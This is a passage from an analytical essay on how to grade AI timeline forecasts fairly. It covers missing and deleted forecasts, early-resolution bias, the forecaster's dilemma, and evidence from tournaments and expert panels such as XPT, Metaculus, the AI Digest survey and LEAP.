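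Deleted forecasts can survive in other people's writing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses Anthropic's forecast and gives it a probability of around 6%. It also defines "powerful AI" more exactly, so that the forecast can be tested against events. A grader can use a critic's quotation as evidence of what Anthropic forecast, but the more exact definition is Redwood's. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) pairs its quotations from news stories with archived copies, so readers can check the context.

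Screenshots also help recover deleted forecasts. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) explains that people take them partly in case a post is later deleted. People probably screenshot controversial posts more often than dull ones, and a screenshot alone is weak proof of a post's wording or date. Critics' quotations also bias the record towards forecasts the critics expect to fail.

Podcasts and interviews preserve forecasts that people never wrote down. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), for example, covers how Lifland forecast the growth of AI abilities and his later views on the speed of the final stages. For each forecast, the grader should record the exact words, when the person said them, the date of the copy and how the grader found it. If forecasts found through critics are right much less often than those from the author's own site, the way the grader finds forecasts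 is affecting the result.

### Extracting every forecast

Once the texts are collected, someone has to pick out every forecast in them, including the forgettable ones. Arb's readers did this by hand. When Spicer tested o1 on Asimov's newspaper article, the model split some of Arb's vaguer predictions into several specific ones and missed four others. Spicer thought it had merged two of these, a space station and a return to the Moon, with other predictions about space. It had probably skipped the other two, on birth rates and population policy, because he had asked only for predictions about technology.

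Splitting or merging predictions can change a hit rate even when every grade is fair. Suppose an author predicted a space station, a Moon base and a Mars colony by 2000, and only the station was built. If a grader counts these separately, the author got one in three right. If the grader merges them into "large settlements in space", the author has a single miss. If the grader keeps the two failures but splits the station into three correct predictions about its launch, crew and purpose, the hit rate becomes three in five. Better models can't fix this by reading more carefully, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as one forecast and apply that rule to every author. The rule might count each event that could happen or fail to happen independently of the others as one forecast.

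Spicer reported over 60% agreement on scores, but with only ten matched predictions the true rate could be from about 40% to 90%. He had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's harsher scores closer to Arb's, so the test was not fully independent. He switched to a Toronto Star piece after requests about a New York Times piece by Asimov kept triggering a content filter. A grader on a larger project would need to log such failures, because the rejected texts would otherwise be another unrecorded gap.

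### Scoring forecasts that change

Forecasters who follow the evidence revise their forecasts, which leaves several versions to score. A grader needs both the first and the latest to count early errors and give credit for learning. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, keeps enough of its forecasting history for a grader to examine both. Its post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's medians back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021, and later posts extend the record.

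| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

By November 2026, the forecasts had moved to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, Kokotajlo's median from January 2024 will have been more accurate than the one he gave two years later.

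The November post also reports a miss that readers could not see from the new dates alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the 1.7 estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score of more than 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. The outcome is still uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

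One way to score a forecast's whole history is to weight each version's score by how long that version stood. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance for nine months, then 90% for three months, and the event happens. The first version has a Brier score of 0.81 and the last 0.01. The time-weighted score is 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.61, which is better than the 0.81 for saying 10% all year but much worse than the 0.01 for saying 90% all year. Comparisons between people should use forecasts that stood on the same dates, because a later forecast can draw on more evidence.

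The versions of a forecast being compared also have to refer to the same thing. According to the AI Futures Project, The Washington Post compared the 2027 date in the scenario with Kokotajlo's later median. His median at publication was already 2028, so the comparison exaggerated how far he had moved. The oldest entries are even less certain. The median of 2070 listed for him in 2018 is a later guess based on the 30% chance he had given to human-level AI by 2040.

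The definition of what a forecast covers can also change. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said their forecasts would now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for other causes of delay, although some of the forecasters had been assuming no such delays. The AI Futures Project edited those materials to match the new rule. If governments slow AI down, an older forecast might count as wrong while a newer one would not apply, so a grader may need an archived copy to tell which rule a forecast used.

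In the same update, the group re-estimated the pace of progress at 70–90% of what *AI 2027* had predicted, compared with its February figure of about 65%. It had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the two figures cover different sets of predictions. Readers can tell this only because the group disclosed the change.

### Estimating how many are still missing

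Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many forecasts nobody has found. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one search finds 30 forecasts, another finds 24, and 18 appear in both. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different forecasts. The second search found 18 of the 30 that the first had found, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the forecasts, its 24 imply a total of

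30 × 24 / 18 = 40

and about four are still missing.

The calculation assumes that finding a forecast in one search makes it no more or less likely to turn up in the other. It also depends on matching the forecasts correctly. If one searcher merges predictions that the other lists separately, and the searchers recognise only 16 of the 18 matches, the estimate rises to 45.

It is more serious if both searches miss the same forecasts. If authors deleted 20 further forecasts and left no copies, neither search could find them. The overlap would stay at 18 and the estimate at 40, although the true total was 60. The estimate can also be too low when every forecast can be found. Suppose there are 20 famous forecasts that each search has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones that the first search has a 30% chance of finding and the second 15%. On average, the searches would again find 30 and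 24, with 18 in common. The estimate would again be about 40 instead of 60, because both searches tend to find the same famous forecasts.

Searching by different routes reduces this error. One search might cover archived copies of the forecasters' own sites, and another might cover critics' quotations and podcast transcripts. If the routes barely overlap by design, for example because one covers only writing and the other only speech, the estimate will be too high instead. Neither search will find forecasts that people kept private.

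Suppose that 16 of the 36 recovered forecasts were right, a hit rate of 44%. If only four are missing, the true rate lies between 40% and 50%, depending on how many of those four were right. If 24 are missing, it could be anywhere from 27% to 67%.

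## Scoring forecasts whose deadlines have not passed

Even a grader who has recovered every forecast a person made will usually find that many are still open. Setting these aside and scoring only the rest can give a badly wrong result, even when the forecasts were perfect.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a 30% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly at three percentage points a year, and these odds are correct. After six years, about 18 milestones have happened. None has failed, because the other 82 still have four years left. A grader who scores only the settled forecasts finds that all 18 milestones happened, not 30% of them, and concludes that the forecaster badly underestimated AI. The 18 forecasts have a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

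Waiting another three years doesn't help, because by then 27 milestones have happened and none has failed. The failures, about 70 of them, all enter the record at the deadline. The same forecasts then have perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21.

### Events that happen early

Most real records have staggered deadlines, which weaken the surprisingly-early bias but do not remove it. Lehmann simulated 100,000 random events with different deadlines and a forecaster who knew the true odds of each. He checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time, and at the first nine, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had said. The forecasts matched the outcomes only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

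Lehmann then measured the effect on Metaculus, a website where people post probability forecasts and earn reputation points for accuracy. In August 2024 he collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled events. Only 35 had deadlines still to come. One was the Taliban capturing the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which had already happened. Including those 35 raised the share of events that happened at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

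A shift of that size would rarely change anyone's opinion of a forecaster. But fewer than 2% of the events in Lehmann's data had settled while their deadlines were still in the future. In a collection of long-range AI forecasts, such events could make up most of what a grader has to score.

Lehmann's example from geology is closer to that case. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next thirty years. In 2019 a series of earthquakes with magnitudes up to 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because if many areas each have a small chance, a few of them will have an early earthquake. Lehmann sees no way to judge the published forecasts until 2038 unless the grader makes assumptions about how the risk is spread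 over the years.

### Forecasts that something will not happen

Now suppose an optimist says all 100 milestones will happen within ten years, and a sceptic says none will. After six years 18 have happened, so the optimist is right and the sceptic wrong on every forecast that can be scored. By the deadline only 30 have happened, so the sceptic is right about 70 milestones and the optimist about 30.

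Collectors of forecasts can make this worse by leaving out one side, as the MIRI dataset did with Kapor's half of the bet against Kurzweil. AI Impacts found that the dataset also contained several forecasts of AI in 70 years from a group whose members had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The dataset included the first answer as a forecast and left out the other two, so nearly any group would have seemed to expect AI in 70 years, whatever most of its members thought.

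The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a public list of sceptical forecasts since January 2018, many of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast is proved wrong if the event happens before that year, but normally can't be proved right until the year arrives. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks scored seven forecasts before their deadlines. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. The taxi company Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks did not believe it would grow fivefold the year after.

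That argument is persuasive, and Brooks had loosened his definition of "driverless" in a way that made the forecast easier to disprove. He marked six of the seven forecasts as right and admitted that the other, regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026, had been too optimistic. Still, early scoring relies on judgement, and Brooks was judging his own record. A forecaster could score the safe forecasts early and leave the doubtful ones open. An outside grader could reduce this risk by applying one rule to the whole list, such as settling any forecast that several independent judges consider at least 98% certain.

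A "no earlier than" forecast also stays correct however long after its date the event happens. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. A grader can credit him for doubting the faster schedules others announced, but not for knowing when people would reach Mars.

### Counting only the failures

People also judge AI forecasting by its failed forecasts, which over-represent short timelines. Armstrong and Sotala looked at 15 forecasts of human-level AI that had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. Their timelines were about as long as those in the full collection. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors.

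AI Impacts objected that a forecast of AI in ten years can fail long before a forecast of AI in thirty years made on the same day. In its example, people have divided their forecasts evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years for three decades, and AI has not arrived by 2010. With ten forecasts of each length in 1980, 1990 and 2000, the record at the end of 2010 would look like this:

| Year of forecast | AI in ten years | AI in twenty years | AI in thirty years |
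|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 failed |
| 1990 | 10 failed | 10 failed | 10 open |
| 2000 | 10 failed | 10 open | 10 open |
| Total failed | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Half of the failed forecasts are ten-year ones, although only a third of all the forecasts were. If people in 2010 still divided their forecasts evenly among ten, twenty and thirty years, the full collection would not resemble the failures. It would match only if they forecast quite differently, for example by making 60 ten-year forecasts, 30 twenty-year forecasts and no thirty-year ones. So the resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala noticed, if anything, suggests that forecasts had changed.

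This distortion depends on how the forecasts' time horizons compare with the gap between old and new forecasts. If a century separated the two groups in the example, all the old forecasts would have failed and the distortion would disappear. In the MIRI dataset, the typical horizon and the typical gap are both around twenty years, so the distortion matters.

AI Impacts avoided this selection bias by comparing all the forecasts from before 2000 with all those since, whether or not they had failed. The shares of people in the two groups who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Armstrong and Sotala may therefore have been right that people were still making similar forecasts, even though their evidence didn't support that claim.

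Similar forecasts are not necessarily bad. AI Impacts' overview of forecasting accuracy treats the similarity as only weak evidence that forecasters ignore new information. Someone who thinks AI has a steady 3% chance of arriving each year will always give it even odds of arriving within about 23 years. They would seem to keep postponing the date, even though their estimate of the yearly odds had not changed.

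All 90 forecasts in the table also concern the same event, so they are much closer to one test of a shared expectation than to 90 separate tests. Until AI arrives, every settled forecast must be wrong, so the hit rate at the end of 2010 is 0%. If AI had then arrived in 2015, all 30 open forecasts would have come true on the same day, raising the hit rate to 33%.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often ask who predicted an event only after something dramatic has happened. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had foreseen it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, though an appeals court later acquitted them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on extreme events can make a deliberately bad forecast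 look better than a perfect one.

One simulation produced 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it honestly. Another always forecast the long-run average, zero. The third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it, a large exaggeration given that only 5% of outcomes were above 1.64.

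| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores ten times worse than the honest forecaster overall but better on the highest outcomes. In most of those cases, the unpredictable part happened to be large, so even the best possible forecast was too low.

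The same thing happens with the 100 milestones. After six years, 18 have happened. On those 18, a pundit who gave each milestone a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecaster who knew the true odds scores 0.49. At the deadline, the pundit scores 0.57 over all 100 and the forecaster scores 0.21. Someone who predicts a crash in AI investment every year can benefit in the same way if people check the forecast only after a crash.

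The mistake is to choose cases by their outcome. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this with supermarket sales. If an item sold no units on a given day, any forecast of average sales above zero was too high. A manager who checked only the items that sold nothing would therefore think the forecasts were always too high. Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead, for example by taking every event a forecaster gave a 10% chance and checking whether about one in ten happened.

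A grader who cares most about extreme events can use a score designed for them. Suppose forecasters give the probability that an AI system will exceed each possible mark on a test. The grader can score just the probabilities for high marks, but must do so for every test, including those where the system did poorly. False alarms then worsen the score of a forecaster who always expects a high mark. Under such a score, the honest forecaster in the simulation had an average error of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. This method requires probabilities, and Lerch and colleagues know of no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts.

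They also found that these specialised scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad. Applying an ordinary score to all the outcomes is usually enough. The dilemma also becomes less serious when events are highly predictable. If the evidence had made a breakthrough in AI nearly certain, a forecaster who missed it would deserve the blame.

### How early credit changes forecasts

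Scoring can also change the forecasts themselves, because forecasters can adjust what they say to how people will judge them. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study forecasters who prefer to get credit sooner. If an event can happen early but can't be ruled out early, these forecasters can look good quickly only by having given it a high probability.

Their example is a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. If the players are evenly matched, she has a 50% chance of winning the match in the second game and a 25% chance of winning it in the third, or 75% in all. Her opponent can't win before the third game. For a forecaster who receives a Brier score as soon as the match ends, the most rewarding probability to report is

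(p + ed) / (1 + ed)

where p is the true probability, e is the probability of an early win, and d is the extra value the forecaster puts on early credit. If early credit is worth 20% more, the best report is (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 77%. With no preference for early credit, or no chance of an early win, honesty pays best.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this exaggeration in the records of 202 Metaculus forecasters. They compared 775 events with scheduled dates to 798 that could happen early, and used only events whose deadlines had passed so that the surprisingly-early bias could not affect the result. For scheduled events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9%. For equally common events that could happen early, it was 36.4%. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each person's forecasts only with that person's other forecasts.

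Impatience may not be the cause. Hoga and Lehmann point to a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen and got forecasts that were too low. This counts against a simple habit of giving high numbers. But someone who sincerely overestimates the chance of sudden events would produce the same pattern without seeking early credit.

Inflated forecasts can hide the surprisingly-early bias. If forecasters overstate the chance of an event and the grader counts too many early arrivals, the two errors partly cancel and the forecasters look better calibrated than they are. Half of the forecasts in the data covered less than four months, and Hoga and Lehmann expect more exaggeration over longer periods. They could not test this because most of the long-range forecasts on Metaculus had not reached their deadlines.

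### Waiting for the deadline

The simplest remedy is to score a forecast only after its deadline, even if the event happened years earlier. Lehmann removed the 35 early events from his data for this reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same rule for testing AI models on past questions. Suppose someone in 2025 asks a model to forecast, as if from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so any answer already known in 2025 must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way.

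The rule leaves out a lot of data. For the 100 milestones, a grader would have nothing to score for ten years. Forecasters can shorten the wait by setting early deadlines. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes forecasts for the following year. It has graded 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. Early arrivals don't distort this record, but it provides little evidence about whether the same people can forecast ten years ahead.

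Waiting for the deadline also does not solve the problem of short timelines. All 60 failed forecasts in the earlier table had reached their deadlines, yet half were ten-year forecasts. To learn whether forecasting has improved, a grader should compare forecasts of the same length, such as ten-year forecasts from 1980 with those from 2000.

### Counting the events expected so far

If forecasters say how their probabilities are spread over time, a grader can score the forecasts before their deadlines pass. The forecaster with 100 milestones expected 18 of them within six years, so if about 18 have happened by then, the forecasts fit the results so far. This comparison also uses the 82 open forecasts, because each had some chance of coming true by now.

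Levermore (2023) applied this method to a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers estimated when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. From their answers, Levermore roughly estimated the chance they gave each task of becoming feasible by February 2023. These chances added up to about nine tasks, and he judged that ten had become feasible. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as soon.

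Ten is close to nine, but the test was not very demanding. If the tasks were independent, chance would often move the total by two or more in either direction, so any result from about 5 to 14 would have fit Levermore's estimates. AI tasks also tend to become feasible together, which widens that range. Levermore thought the number achieved could be anywhere from 7 to 15, because some tasks were hard to judge.

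Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and produce a good total. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster in writing and coding than the researchers expected, and more slowly in games and robotics. His count ends in early 2023, before the period in which Todd found that AI experts had underestimated progress, so it can't show how accurate the researchers' later dates have been.

### Asking for a probability for each year

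The comparison with events expected so far works best when forecasters have given a probability for each year. If they gave only a final figure, the grader has to guess how to spread it across the years. An even spread of 30% over ten years implies 18 of the 100 milestones by the end of year six. If the yearly chance rises in a straight line from zero, as it might for someone who expects AI progress to accelerate, the same 30% implies only about 11. A count of 18 would suggest that this forecaster had expected progress to be slower than it was.

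Lehmann considers yearly probabilities the best solution, because a grader can then score everything up to the present. At the end of year six, the forecaster's 18% for each milestone gets a Brier score of about 0.15 across all 100 milestones, including those that have not happened. If the Geological Survey had published yearly figures, graders could have begun testing its earthquake forecasts long before 2038.

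Forecasters have to do more work to produce such figures, and how the question is asked can change their answers. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of it arriving within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%. A grader should therefore not compare forecasters who answered different kinds of question.

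Forecasters who give yearly probabilities are still tempted to exaggerate if they get credit as soon as an event happens. Hoga and Lehmann favour asking whether an event will happen by a fixed date and withholding the score until then. Several such dates can cover a long period, but forecasters may stop caring about the last one if it is too far away. The method also works only where somebody controls the scoring. A commentator who correctly predicts an early date for an AI breakthrough will get attention at once, even if a grader withholds the score.

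## Forecasts recorded in advance: tournaments, panels and archives

Someone who grades forecasts after the event has to find them, estimate how many are missing and decide how to treat those still unresolved. Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes can avoid most of that work. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason.

A record of forecasts resists survivorship bias only if the organiser fixes the participants, questions and scoring rule at the start. Fixing the list of participants means that people who do badly or lose interest still count. Questions and scoring rules written later can be chosen to favour a particular participant. Each forecast needs a date, and forecasters should be able to add revisions but not delete the original. The organiser then has to publish every result, and should also show which questions were cancelled. Bright Line Watch's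 *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a collection of forecasts made by AI systems, keeps cancelled questions on the page, so readers can check whether the cancellations helped anyone.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 169 people for a tournament about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on these threats, mostly from universities, research labs and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them with people of their own type, and then in groups that mixed the two. FRI promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

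Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute later gave 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The difference is too small to affect the findings, but a reader would need the list of participants to tell which count is right.

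By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
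| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

The three questions about test scores were due to settle in June 2025 whatever the scores were. The Olympiad question asked what year AI would win gold, so it could settle by mid-2025 only if AI had already won. Including it therefore introduces some surprisingly-early bias. Without it, the averages rise to 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30.0% for the experts, so both groups still underestimated AI. But this finding rests on very few questions, and the three tests measure the same language models, which tend to improve on all of them at once.

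The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

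In these examples, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

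FRI also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions suited such rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Still, a forecaster's record looks much less impressive when compared with these rules than with the general public.

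FRI wanted to learn whether accurate short-run forecasters shared a particular view of the long run. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. On this evidence, short-run accuracy is no guide to whether the optimists or the pessimists about human extinction deserve more trust. FRI could have missed a weak link, though, because only a few of the settled questions were about AI.

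The next large batch of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

The experts in FRI's tournament would have looked better if it had asked more about AI and less about hydrogen. A Metaculus tournament shows how much the mix of subjects can influence a result even when every question is about AI. Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions, and Metaculus offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer.

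Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether Metaculus's combined forecast had overestimated or underestimated progress. He found no bias in either direction across all the questions, because errors on different subjects cancelled out. The forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto also doubted that some of the questions had much to do with AI progress, such as those about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. If the organisers had replaced those with more questions about test scores, the same forecasters would have seemed too cautious about AI.

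The combined forecast only narrowly beat chance, with an average score of 0.70 on a scale where spreading probability evenly over all possible answers earns zero. The average for all such numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, answered by a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on its 11 settled numerical questions. Its questions were different and may have been easier, so the higher score doesn't show that the more select group forecast better.

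*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a narrower survey by the publisher AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The research group Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
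|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
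| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents did well on most of the tests, but they expected only about half of the companies' actual revenue and more than three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. Prieto's forecasters had underestimated test scores and slightly overestimated economic measures, so AI forecasters do not make one consistent mistake that a reader could correct for.

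The combined forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The organisers could separate the two groups only because the answers were dated.

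The organisers may have caused some of the other errors. They told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a government institute had already measured 45%. They also used a revenue figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the correct starting revenue was about $6.4 billion. Even if respondents had tripled that, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains only part of the error.

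Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of those for revenue. Many respondents were therefore too sure of their revenue forecasts.

As in FRI's tournament, people with different views of the future had similar short-run accuracy. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI found that this half forecast the test results slightly less accurately than the others, but the difference was well within chance. One explanation is that someone who thinks the tests are a poor guide to useful work can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for such machines.

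AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that forecasters with a median date of 2030 were about right on test scores, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. Forecasters who expected later dates were just as accurate, which weakens this inference because the scores fit their dates equally well.

### Volunteers, dropouts and skipped questions

AI Digest recruited respondents through its newsletter, X account and contacts. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their scores are weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

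FRI began a more representative project in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which surveys the same experts roughly once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. FRI drew up lists of leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, so readers can see how many people took part. It ties part of the payment to accuracy.

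| Type of expert | On the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |

Experts who joined by other routes, such as a colleague's recommendation, brought the panel to 339. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety research, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of participants. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of participants.

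Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to the answers of over-represented groups and more to the others. The results hardly changed, but weighting can only correct for differences that FRI measured. If the lab employees who replied had more cautious views than those who didn't, giving their answers more weight would make the panel more cautious without making it more representative.

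Forecasters also drop out of the LEAP panel. At least one of its first three surveys was completed by 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. *Wave 2* (2025) has answers from 277 of those experts and 58 of those superforecasters. Across the two groups, 264 people completed both the first survey and the eighth, which ran in spring 2026.

Following the same people gives a cleaner measurement of how opinions change. The first and eighth surveys asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares only people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases reflect changed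 opinions, whereas if the comparison had included everyone who answered either survey, some of the rise might have come from sceptics leaving.

Dropouts could affect how some of the panel's questions resolve. One is whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Suppose 45 of 100 panellists think it does and 55 think it doesn't. If 15 of those 55 have stopped answering, the vote is 45 out of 85, or 53%, and the question resolves as yes. FRI would need to survey former members too, or at least publish how they voted before they left.

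Skipped questions cause a similar problem for individuals. Every question in the AI Digest survey was optional, and the number of answers fell from 380 on the first question to 317 on the last two. Suppose two equally good forecasters average a Brier score of 0.1 on ten easy questions and 0.4 on ten hard ones. If one answers all twenty, she scores 0.25, while the other, who answers the ten easy questions and only two of the hard ones, scores a better 0.15. An organiser can largely remove this advantage by comparing each forecast with others on the same question.

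### What the expert panel has shown so far

FRI appears not to have published overall accuracy scores for the expert panel yet. Some of the panel's forecasts already look much too slow. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and Todd puts the score in September 2026 at 94%. The experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

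In its eighth survey, FRI asked about the length of software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The median expert expected the best AI to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

These cases all suggest that the experts were too cautious, but some of that agreement comes from surprisingly-early bias, because by 2026 a forecast for 2030 can have proved too low but not yet too high. Questions whose dates have passed are better evidence. According to Todd, most forecasters on the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, which is also an underestimate but a much smaller one.

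### Questions that go wrong

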